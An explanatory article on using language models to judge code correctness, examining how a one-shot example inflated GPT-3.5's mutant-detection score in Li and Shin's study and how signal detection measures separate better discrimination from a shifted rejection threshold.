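# How prompt structure and one-shot examples change language models' verdicts on code, and how to separate prompt effects from ability

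## What does it mean to ask a model whether code is correct?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers mostly use these models to write code, but a model can also assess existing code. Someone gives it a description of what a program should do, then the program, and asks whether the program fits the description. The model's yes or no is its verdict, and a model in this role is called a judge (or "LLM-as-a-judge" in the research literature). The judge answers from the text alone, without running the program, roughly as a colleague might after reading the code. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this execution-free judging in *CodeJudgeBench*. It is attractive because nobody has to build and maintain an environment in which thousands of solutions can run.

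*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (Li and Shin, 2024) uses an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The description asks for a function that adds two numbers, x and y, and the correct program is `return x + y`. Changing one character produces `return x - y`, which gives -1 for the inputs 2 and 3 instead of 5. Software testers call a program altered by one small edit a mutant. Both versions are valid code with the same grammatical structure, so a judge that checks only whether code looks well formed will accept them both.

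### The parts of a judging prompt

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Li and Shin designed theirs around a clear task definition, a structured input and explicit criteria. It helps to separate out two further parts, the form of the answer and an optional solved example, because each of the five can change while the program under judgement stays the same. Here is a complete prompt for the mutant, with labels in capitals that the model would not see:

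```
TASK DEFINITION    You will see a description of a function and
                   some code. Decide whether the code is correct.

INPUT LAYOUT       Description: Add two numbers x and y.
                   Code:
                   def add(x, y):
                       return x - y

JUDGING CRITERIA   Code is correct only if it does what the
                   description asks on every valid input.
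                   Ignore style and speed.

PROMPT EXAMPLE     Here is a solved case.
(optional)         Description: Return the larger of a and b.
                   Code: def larger(a, b): return min(a, b)
                   Answer: 2

ANSWER FORMAT      Reply with one digit: 1 if the code is
                   correct, 2 if it is not.
```

This prompt is zero-shot without the solved case and one-shot with it ("shot" means an example). The example gives the model more text to condition on but does not change its weights. It shows the form of the reply, the sort of fault that counts, and the answer "2", which appears a few lines above the place where the model must write its own answer.

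### From probabilities to a verdict

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. After the prompt above, nearly all the probability should fall on "1" and "2". Say the model gives 0.6 to "2" and 0.4 to "1".

A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and the model rejects the program in about six runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 it rejects in about 69% of runs. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token, here rejection, approaches 100%. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), who built an earlier benchmark called CodeJudge-Eval, ran all their models at temperature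 0.

That choice removes the randomness of sampling, but it also hides how close the verdict was. A new wording flips the verdict if it raises the probability of "2" from 0.49 to 0.51, but not if it raises it from 0.55 to 0.95, a much larger change.

### Where the true answers come from

Scoring a verdict requires knowing whether the code is actually correct. Most benchmarks determine this by running the program on a suite of tests. Jiang and colleagues label a solution good if it passes every unit test for its problem and bad if it fails any. HumanEval counts a program as correct only if its outputs match those of a reference solution on all the test inputs. Mutation studies instead start with a program known to be correct and deliberately break it.

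All of these can go wrong, as the addition example shows. One of HumanEval's tests for it checks that `add(1, 0)` gives 1. The mutant passes because 1 - 0 is also 1. Another test, `add(0, 1)`, catches it. If the suite had only the first test, the mutant would be labelled "correct", and a judge that rightly rejected it would be marked wrong. This is why Zhao and colleagues threw out problems with few tests. They required more than 20 tests per problem at the introductory level, more than 80 at interview level and more than 40 at competition level, which left only 457 of 5,000 problems. Reference solutions can also mislabel code, because any bug in them becomes part of the standard. Where a description allows several right outputs, comparing against the reference marks all but one as wrong.

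Larger programs leave more room for tests to miss things. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which a model must write a patch and hidden tests check whether it works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches. It found that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Some had functional faults that the tests had missed, while others were badly written. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the original human patches when these came up for review again without labels, so the gap is partly noise and partly a different idea of what "correct" should cover. A judging prompt with vague criteria leaves open whether the model should apply the tests' standard or the maintainers'.

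Tests also fail correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working patch that gave the function another name crashed before any tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

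The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen from those a strong model kept failing, where broken tests are concentrated. It amounts to at least 82 or so problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but had to withdraw the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject good code, and others accept incomplete fixes. In one task, the description showed a single leading space, but the hidden tests required two.

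Injected faults avoid some of this, since the experimenter knows what changed, but an edit may change a program's text without changing its behaviour. For example, changing `return x + y` to `return y + x` gives the same sum for every pair of numbers. A study that counts such an equivalent mutant as faulty will penalise a judge for accepting a correct program. Choosing edits carefully makes these cases rarer, but Li and Shin note that detecting them is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether the two behave alike.

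### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once every program has a label, each verdict falls into one of four cells. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports real counts for these cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 formal specifications (precise statements of what a program must do, rather than programs), and the benchmark's own tests provided the labels.

| Truth | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
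| Correct (336) | 310 | 26 (false rejections) |
| Faulty (191) | 49 (false acceptances) | 142 (detections) |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the judge rejects, 142 of 191, or 74%. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the judge accepts, 49 of 191, or 26%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the judge rejects, 26 of 336, or 8%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so it does not depend on the ratio of correct to faulty items in the experiment.

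Plain accuracy does depend on that mix, sometimes heavily. In the easiest version of CodeJudge-Eval, the judge chooses between "correct", "does not compile" and "has other errors". Always answering "has other errors" scores 81.2%, because most of the code falls into that category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.1%, slightly worse than this rule, which ignores the code, but it did much better than the rule on a measure that weights the three answers equally.

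The usual fix for yes/no verdicts is balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate on correct programs and the rejection rate on faulty ones. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, but the measure can still hide whether a judge accepts too many faulty programs or rejects too many correct ones. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 58% to 74% for a Qwen3-Coder model judging its own solutions on five problem sets. It also reports the share of solutions that passed the tests and the share that the model accepted, and the acceptance rates for correct and faulty programs can be calculated from these figures. On the BigCodeBench set the model was far too lenient, accepting about 82% of the correct programs and 65% of the faulty ones. On a set of Java problems it accepted only about 49% of the correct programs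 and 20% of the faulty ones.

Papers don't name these errors consistently. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the positive class is correct code, so a "false positive" is a buggy program that the judge accepted. In work on bug detection, the positive class is usually the bug, and a "false positive" is correct code flagged as buggy. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which class is positive. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

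Which of the two errors matters more depends on what the verdict is for. In code review, a false acceptance lets a bug into the product, while a false rejection makes a developer spend time investigating a fault that isn't there. After enough false rejections, developers stop reading the warnings. When a company uses a judge to filter training data, false acceptances mean the next model is trained on broken programs. False rejections remove correct programs, and the loss may not be random if the judge tends to reject unusual or difficult solutions. When a judge scores other models, either error can put them in the wrong order. There is no general rule about which error judges make more often. According to research that *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews, smaller and open models often pass incorrect code as correct, whereas *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found substantial false rejection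 even under a minimal prompt.

### How researchers benchmark code judges

CodeJudgeBench is a good example of the standard practice and of what that practice leaves out. Jiang and colleagues took 1,055 competition problems, had strong models answer them, ran the tests, and paired one passing answer with one failing answer to the same problem. Adding code repair and test-writing tasks brought the total to 5,352 pairs. The judge sees both answers and must pick the better one, with no ties allowed, so guessing scores 50%. Each pair is judged twice with the order swapped, which is sensible because some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on which answer came first.

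Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 judges, all models from 2025 or before, with an average of 82%. Models that reason at length before answering did far better than those that do not, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 59%. The "hard" pairs are the ones that most of a group of top judges had got wrong, which helps explain why many judges scored below 50% on them.

Asking a model which of two answers is better is a different question from asking whether one program is correct, and it is easier to score. A judge that would reject both answers if it saw them separately must still choose one, so its choice doesn't show how readily it rejects code in general. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each answer alone from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. In code review, the model usually judges a single program, so its readiness to reject has a large effect on the verdict.

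### Ability and performance

All of these numbers measure performance, which is what a model scored on certain programs under a certain prompt and set-up. Ability is what the model could do if the set-up brought it out, and nobody observes that directly. The two can differ widely. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and token limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly. METR likewise says that its result does not show a fundamental limit of capability, because better prompting might well fix many of the rejected patches. It also matters which ability is meant, since Zhao and colleagues found that a model that can write a correct solution to a problem may still misjudge other people's solutions to it.

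A model's score on writing code can be treated as a minimum estimate of its ability, because if a patch works and the model had not memorised it, the model was able to write it. A score on judging code gives no such minimum, because a model that habitually gives the same verdict can be right without assessing the code. If every program in a test is faulty, a judge that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% even if it cannot tell good code from bad. When that rate rises after a change of prompt, the model may have become better at telling good code from bad (its discriminability, d', went up), or it may only need less evidence before it rejects (its decision threshold, c, went down). Li and Shin's result is ambiguous in this way, because a single solved example raised GPT-3.5's average score from 33 to 85 on a test in which every scored program was faulty.

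## What happened when one example was added to a code-checking prompt?

Li and Shin, of the University of Sheffield, wanted to measure how well language models read code, because the benchmarks of the time mostly measured how well they write it. Earlier work tested whether a model could recover a program's grammatical structure, which is the same for `x + y` and `x - y`. Their method, Mutation-based Consistency Testing, introduces errors into correct programs and checks whether the model reports them. They published it at CAIN 2024, a conference on AI engineering, and their *Replication Package* is public.

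### The algorithm and its gate

The method needs a model, a set of correct programs with their descriptions, and some rules for altering programs, which testers call mutation operators. It has four steps:

1. Show the model a description with its correct program and ask whether the two match.
2. If the model answers no, drop that program. If it answers yes, generate mutants of it.
3. Show the model the same description with each mutant and ask the same question.
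4. Count a pass for each mutant that the model rejects and a fail for each one that it accepts.

The score is a detection rate, calculated as the number of passes divided by the number of mutants judged, times 100. The correct programs determine which mutants are included, but verdicts on the correct programs don't count toward the score.

Step 2 prevents a model from scoring 100 by always answering "no match", because such a model never accepts an original program and so has no mutants to be scored on. It also makes each pass more informative. If the model accepted a program and then rejected it after one small edit, the edit probably caused the change.

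The gate doesn't stop a judge that guesses, though. A judge that ignores the code and rejects 85% of programs at random would accept 15% of the originals, which pass the gate, and then reject 85% of their mutants, for a score of 85. The false rejection rate, which is the share of originals rejected at the gate, would expose this judge, but the algorithm discards it.

### Programs, faults and settings

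The correct programs came from HumanEval-X, which extends HumanEval's 164 Python problems to C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and Rust. Li and Shin chose four mutation operators that work in all six languages:

| Operator | Example of the edit |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator replacement | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Relational operator replacement | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Literal value replacement | `10` becomes `9` |
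| Statement deletion | one line disappears |

Applying these wherever possible produced 38,018 mutants, too many to send to a paid model, so Li and Shin drew 100 at random for each combination of language and operator, 2,400 in total. They gave the same 2,400 to the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could write correct solutions to 47.1% of the HumanEval problems, and GPT-4 to 67.0%.

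The prompt introduces a program description and its code, presents them under separate labels, and ends with the criteria. The model should answer "1" if the code matches the description functionally and syntactically, "completely without any minor inconsistency", and "2" otherwise. This standard is strict and slightly odd, since an English description has no syntax for the code to match. The prompt also provides no option for uncertainty.

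In preliminary runs, both models gave different answers to the same prompt and added unrequested details. Li and Shin therefore set the temperature to 0.2 and limited the output to one token. The low temperature only reduces the randomness, although they describe it as making the models deterministic. A model that puts a probability of 0.6 on "2" will reject the program in about 88% of runs at this setting, by the formula given earlier. The token limit has a larger effect, because it makes the model give its verdict without first writing out any reasoning.

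For the one-shot prompt, Li and Shin appended a solved case to the end of this text. Its description asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct program computes the distance as `abs(elem - elem2)`, and the altered one has `abs(elem * elem2)`. The faulty code is followed by a statement that it does not match the description, the corrected code, and the line "So the correct answer is: 2". The example therefore demonstrates a comparison between the faulty program and a repaired one, which the judge's own output has no room for.

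### The scores

Without an example, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5. Its scores ranged from 81.5 for relational operators to 90.3 for arithmetic operators, and from 77.8 for Java to 89.3 for Python. GPT-3.5 missed almost four out of five changed literal values, and it noticed only about half the time even when a whole line was missing.

Li and Shin also fitted a decision tree, which uses branching rules to predict from features of the program and the model whether a verdict will be right. For GPT-4, the best rule was to predict "right" every time. For GPT-3.5, the prediction depended first on the operator and then on length, and the tree predicted that the model would miss the fault in code longer than 183 tokens. This could mean that GPT-3.5 loses track of details in longer code, or that it judges code correct unless a fault stands out.

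The example changed GPT-3.5's scores in every one of the 24 combinations. Overall, its detections rose from 791 of the 2,400 mutants to 2,045, or from an average of 32.96 to 85.21. These are some of the individual scores, including the largest gain and the smallest:

| Language and edit | Zero-shot | One-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, arithmetic operator | 42 | 93 | 51 |
| Python, relational operator | 12 | 70 | 58 |
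| Go, literal value | 11 | 79 | 68 |
| Java, literal value | 13 | 61 | 48 |
| Java, deleted statement | 52 | 78 | 26 |
| JavaScript, relational operator | 62 | 94 | 32 |
| Rust, arithmetic operator | 56 | 100 | 44 |
| Rust, literal value | 33 | 100 | 67 |

Li and Shin write in their conclusion that the example lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Judging by the decision tree's error count, GPT-4 detected 2,043 mutants, only two fewer than GPT-3.5 with the example. The comparison was also unequal, because Li and Shin tried the one-shot prompt only on GPT-3.5, as GPT-4 cost too much to run.

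The published figures are slightly inconsistent. In the comparison with GPT-4, GPT-3.5's zero-shot average is 25.7 for relational operators and 51.3 for deleted statements. The detailed scores from the prompt comparison average 30.0 and 42.5 for the same two operators, while the arithmetic figure is 38.7 in both places. Li and Shin don't explain the difference. It is at most nine points, far too small to account for a gain of 52, but comparisons between operators need some caution.

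### Did GPT-3.5 learn to spot the fault it was shown?

One simple explanation is that the example taught GPT-3.5 to look for a particular kind of fault. The solved case has a wrong arithmetic operator, so arithmetic mutants should have gained most. Averaging the detailed scores over the six languages gives a way to check:

| Edit | Zero-shot | One-shot | Gain in points | Net share of misses removed |
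|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | 38.7 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 83% |
| Literal value | 20.7 | 83.0 | 62.3 | 79% |
| Relational operator | 30.0 | 82.7 | 52.7 | 75% |
| Deleted statement | 42.5 | 85.7 | 43.2 | 75% |

Detection of changed literal values rose by about 62 points and of changed arithmetic operators by about 51, although the example shows only an arithmetic fault. The arithmetic mutants started higher, so they had less room to rise. The last column corrects for this by giving the share of the original misses that went away, and on that measure arithmetic comes first by four points. The example may therefore have helped slightly more with the fault it demonstrates, but most of the gain didn't come from recognising that fault. Using the other published zero-shot averages for relational operators and deletions doesn't change this.

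The gain also varied little by programming language. The example is in Python, but the average gain was about the same for Python (57 points), C++ (57) and Rust (58). GPT-3.5 gained almost as much on languages and faults that the example didn't show.

That breadth has two possible causes. GPT-3.5 may have learned something general from the example, such as that a single wrong character can make a program fail. Or the example may have made it more likely to reject code of any kind.

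GPT-3.5 gained most where it had done worst, which Li and Shin take as a sign that the example addresses specific weaknesses. But a general push towards rejection would produce the same pattern. If nearly all scores end up around 85, those that started at 11 must rise more than those that started at 62.

### What else the example changed

The solved case did more than clarify the task, and several of its features could have raised the score without any improvement in judgement.

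The example's answer is "2", which is also the right answer for every mutant in the score. Anything that makes the model more likely to write "2" therefore raises the score, whether the model is reading the code better or is only influenced by seeing that digit in the prompt. Li and Shin report no run in which the example is a correct program with the answer "1". Later experiments vary the labels of examples to separate these effects.

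The example also comes after the program being judged, and the last line before the model's reply states that the correct answer is 2. A few-shot prompt normally puts the solved cases first and the new case last, so that the model answers right after reading what it has to judge.

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models with the same block of five examples in four different positions. On question-answering tasks, putting the examples after the question changed over 30% of the answers without making them more accurate. Smaller models were the most sensitive to placement. Late placement wasn't always harmful, and one large Llama model did much better on school mathematics with the examples at the end.

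None of these tasks involved judging code, and they used five examples rather than one. Position alone would not explain why GPT-3.5's verdicts moved so consistently in one direction, but it could have strengthened any effect the closing "2" had.

The example also comes from HumanEval, the same collection as the test, but this is probably the least important concern. If the 2,400 mutants were spread evenly over the 164 problems, about 15 would belong to the problem in the example, and even a perfect score on those would move the average by less than a point. However, the example has the same kind of description and the same sort of short function as the test items, so the gain might be smaller on code that looks different.

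### Whether the gate ran again

A more serious gap is that Li and Shin don't say whether they repeated step 2 of the algorithm, showing GPT-3.5 the correct programs again with the example in the prompt. If they did, each scored mutant came from a program that the one-shot judge had just accepted. A score of 85 would then be fairly good evidence that it detected the edits, although a guessing judge could still pass step 2. If they reused the programs accepted under the zero-shot prompt, step 2 no longer offers any protection, because a judge that had begun to reject everything would score 100.

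The published scores suggest that all 100 mutants counted in every combination, under both prompts. All 48 scores in the prompt comparison are whole numbers, and the two printed averages are exactly the averages of those numbers. If the gate had run again and removed even a few programs, some of the totals would have dropped below 100 and many scores would have had decimals.

So either GPT-3.5 still accepted every relevant original, or Li and Shin drew replacement mutants, or the gate didn't run again. The last explanation seems most likely. Li and Shin also counted all 2,400 mutants for both models in the comparison with GPT-4, which fits the algorithm only if the sample came from programs that both models had accepted.

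The Rust results are also suspicious. With the example, GPT-3.5 rejected 394 of the 400 Rust mutants, but a good judge should accept the equivalent ones. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), a study of tools that test software with automatically generated inputs, cites earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants could be equivalent. A flawless judge would score 90 if 10% were equivalent and 77 if 23% were. The 77 is lower than the overall scores of both GPT-4 and one-shot GPT-3.5.

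Li and Shin don't report how many equivalent mutants their sample contained, and the Rust part may have had very few. Still, a judge that rejects almost everything would get scores like 100, 100 and 99.

### Two readings of the same gain

Li and Shin argue that the example improved GPT-3.5's understanding by giving it a clearer idea of the context and of what the task requires. This is plausible because the phrase "without any minor inconsistency" is vague, and the example makes it concrete by showing that one wrong operator in an otherwise sound function deserves a "2". GPT-3.5 might already have been able to notice such faults without treating them as grounds for rejection.

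A competing explanation is that the example mainly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "2". At a temperature of 0.2, a small change in probability could have a large effect. Suppose a model ignored the program and always gave "2" the same probability before the temperature was applied. It would reject about 33% of programs if that probability were 46%, and about 85% if it were 59%. GPT-3.5's answers surely depended more on the code than this, but the calculation shows how a modest shift towards one digit can produce a gain of more than 50 points.

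The judge should reject more mutants whether the example helped it understand the task better or only made it stricter. A stricter judge should also reject more correct programs, while one that understands the task better should go on accepting them. Li and Shin report no verdicts on correct programs under either prompt, so their scores can't show which explanation is right. The scores also aren't enough to calculate discriminability and decision threshold, which would measure each effect, because that calculation needs both error rates.

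Other studies of the same model family make the alternative interpretation hard to dismiss. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of correct programs and plausible but faulty ones written by models. GPT-3.5 was about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and was much better at accepting correct programs than at rejecting faulty ones. GPT-4 was about 80% accurate and did not show this bias.

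A judge like GPT-3.5 in that study could become much stricter. If the example raised its detection rate to 85% while its balanced accuracy stayed at 60%, it would reject 65% of correct programs. This projection is rough because the two studies used different prompts and faults.

GPT-3.5 has reached a similar rate under another prompt. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) asked eight models to reason step by step and then judge functions from real Java and Python projects. These included 184 human-written Java functions that pass their tests. GPT-3.5-turbo's reported bias on these functions is -0.72, meaning it rejected about 72% of them. Its verdicts on all the Java code, which also included functions written by models, agreed with the test results only slightly more than expected by chance.

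Real project code is harder to judge than HumanEval problems, partly because a function may call others that the model can't see. But the result shows that GPT-3.5 isn't inherently lenient. It rejected most of the correct code here, although *The Counterfeit Conundrum* found that it accepted incorrect code too often.

Changing the prompt can also reverse this model family's verdict on the same correct program. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), a study of ChatGPT on coding tasks, describes a program that ChatGPT accepted when asked directly but rejected when the prompt used a guiding question.

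None of this proves that Li and Shin's example had the same effect, but it weakens their conclusion that the zero-shot gap of about 51 points between the two models reflects GPT-3.5's inferior understanding of code. One example closed the whole gap without changing the model. If the example improved GPT-3.5's judgement, the zero-shot score greatly understated what the model could do. If the example only made it stricter, the score depends heavily on how readily a model answers "2", and the two models may have differed in that as well. Some of the gap probably does reflect ability, since GPT-4 had a clear lead on the balanced test in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*.

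Other papers have made the missing measurement. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* pairs every correct HumanEval solution with a buggy one and counts both kinds of error, though for newer models. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* includes a design even closer to Li and Shin's. It starts with 332 functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both correctly accepted, then makes one mutant of each. It also includes a rewritten version of each function that looks slightly different but behaves the same, to detect judges that reject any change.

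Repeating the experiment through OpenAI's standard service can no longer fill the gap. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 shut down on 13 September 2024, and the matching GPT-4 was due to follow on 23 October 2026. Li and Shin's public files include their code, the mutants and both models' results, so they may show whether the gate ran again. If they contain no one-shot verdicts on correct programs, the false rejection rate behind the 85 is probably lost. A rerun on current models could show only how this kind of example affects those models.

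## How can a better judge be told from a stricter one?

Discriminability and the decision threshold come from signal detection theory, a method from psychology that applies whenever someone must sort cases into two types. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's uses. Its courtroom example is the closest to a change of prompt. When researchers varied the definition of reasonable doubt in jury instructions, jurors became more or less willing to convict, but their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones did not change.

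### Evidence and a threshold

For a code judge, the signal is a fault and the response is a rejection. The theory assumes that the judge gets some amount of evidence of a fault from reading a program, and rejects the program if that amount exceeds a threshold. Faulty programs produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies among both faulty and correct programs. A correct program with an odd loop may look more suspicious than a mutant with one changed digit. Because the groups overlap, some verdicts will be wrong wherever the threshold is.

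Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with two normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. For code, suppose correct programs average 0 on the evidence scale, faulty programs average 2, and the judge rejects anything above 0.5. It then rejects 93% of the faulty programs and 31% of the correct ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts false rejections to 7%, but it also cuts detection of faulty programs to 69%. Only moving the curves further apart can improve one rate without worsening the other.

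Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. The criterion, c, is the position of the decision threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The midpoint is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so c is -0.5. A negative c means the judge rejects readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to reject.

### Calculating d' and c from verdicts

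Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but if the curves have this shape, the two rejection rates are enough to recover both quantities:

```
d' = z(detection rate) - z(false rejection rate)
c  = -1/2 × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]
```

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about -1.64. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

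In the earlier table of counts, GPT-5.3-Codex rejected 142 of 191 faulty specifications and 26 of 336 correct ones. The z-values of these two rates are 0.65 and -1.42, so d' is about 2.1 and c about 0.4. The model told the two groups apart fairly well and leaned towards accepting. A judge with a d' of 0 is guessing. If a judge's threshold is at the midpoint, a d' of 1 means 69% of its verdicts are right, a d' of 2 means 84%, and a d' of 3 means 93%.

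The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens with GPT-3.5, which, when given the example, rejected all 100 of the Rust mutants with a changed arithmetic operator. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table before calculating the rates. The Rust score becomes 100.5 out of 101, or 99.5%, with a z of about 2.6. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare this with the other common rule, which changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 - 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and on average always underestimated d', while the other rule could bias it in either direction. With 100 trials, a true d' of 1 and an observer who said yes to nearly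 everything, the other rule gave an average d' of only 0.56.

### Two ways to reach a score of 85

Applying the formulas to Li and Shin's averages of 32.96% and 85.21% requires assuming a false rejection rate. If GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs under the zero-shot prompt, then d' was -0.44 + 1.64, or about 1.2, and c was about 1.0. These values indicate a mediocre judge with a strong bias toward accepting programs.

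If the example only moved the threshold, d' is still 1.2. Subtracting d' from the z-value of the new detection rate gives the z-value of the false rejection rate, 1.05 - 1.20, or about -0.16 using unrounded values. This corresponds to a false rejection rate of 44%. If the example improved the judge's discrimination instead, false rejections might have risen only to 10%, and d' would be about 2.3.

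| | Zero-shot | One-shot, only stricter | One-shot, better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (published) | 33% | 85% | 85% |
| False rejection rate (assumed or derived) | 5% | 44% | 10% |
| Discriminability, d' | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Decision threshold, c | 1.0 | -0.4 | 0.1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 71% | 88% |
| Youden's index, J | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

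Both judges would get the same published score, but one flags almost half of all working code and the other flags a tenth of it, a difference a developer would notice at once. The threshold c falls in both columns, so a drop in c doesn't rule out an improvement in discrimination.

The 44% estimate depends heavily on the assumed starting rate of 5%. If GPT-3.5 started with a false rejection rate of 1%, a change of threshold alone would raise it to about 20%. If the rate started at 20%, it would rise to about 74%.

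The algebra of accuracy shows why the published scores can't settle the matter. Let π be the share of faulty programs in a test:

```
accuracy = π × detection rate + (1 - π) × (1 - false rejection rate)
```

When every program is faulty, π is 1, the second term disappears and accuracy equals the detection rate. A detection rate of 85% is compatible with any d'. If the judge also rejects 85% of correct programs, d' is 0, and if it rejects 1% of them, d' is about 3.4. Testing all 38,018 mutants instead of 2,400 would have made the detection rate more precise but given no more information about discrimination.

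Including a few correct programs would have helped much more. Out of 50 correct programs, the stricter judge in the table should reject about 22 and the better judge about 5, so random variation would rarely make the two look alike.

### Which measures move when only the threshold moves?

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's detection rate against its false rejection rate as its threshold varies and its discriminability stays fixed. With a d' of 1.2, the curve passes through 33% detection at 5% false rejections, 64% at 20% and 85% at 44%. A judge that only gets stricter moves along this curve, so a move to a higher curve means that it discriminates better. Guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

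AUROC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty program gives the judge more evidence of a fault than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Because it covers the whole curve, it doesn't change when the threshold moves. Measuring it directly requires a graded score for each program, such as the probability the model gives to "2". With verdicts alone, it can only be estimated from d', assuming that the evidence for faulty and correct programs follows two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC values in the table are estimated this way.

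Youden's index, J, is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, or the height of the judge's current point above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on another scale, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Neither depends on the share of faulty programs in the test, which is why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. But both depend on the threshold. In the table, J rises from 0.28 to 0.42 and balanced accuracy from 64% to 71% for a judge that has only become stricter. Someone could mistake those gains for evidence that the example had made GPT-3.5 better at reading code.

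There is still a good argument for J when a judge is used to compare how often two models write faulty code. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between the two rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J. If the true rates differ by 10 percentage points, the reluctant zero-shot judge would measure an average difference of 2.8 points, and the merely stricter one 4.2. The stricter judge is therefore more useful for this purpose, although it is no better at telling good code from bad. J and balanced accuracy measure how well a judge works at its current threshold, which may be all that matters to someone who has to use the judge as it is.

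In one case, Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a policy. Judge A scores 81% on balanced accuracy and Judge B 75%. Calculating d' from the published counts gives about 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, if both thresholds were midway between them, balanced accuracy would be about 81% for A and 79% for B. Most of the six-point gap therefore comes from B's higher threshold for flagging a response.

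*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similar balanced accuracy can behave very differently. Two models score 65% and 64% at deciding whether a request needs a software tool, but one rarely uses the tool, even when it should, and the other uses it most of the time.

The choice of measure also determines which judges count as equally good. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that any measure calculated from a single pair of rates implies its own ROC curve, made up of all the pairs that give the same value. For J, that curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Holding J at 0.28 would put GPT-3.5's false rejections at 57%, while holding d' at 1.2 would put them at 44%. Whether either figure is right depends on how the evidence is actually distributed.

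### Do changes of prompt move d' or the threshold?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a pattern very close to the "only stricter" column. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, and the prompt always included the reviews that revealed any error. The experimenters varied the account that came with each recommendation, from none to a detailed list of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, adding an account raised false rejections from 39% to 60%, while detection stayed near 100%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and c fell from -0.94 to about -1.6. Discriminability stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

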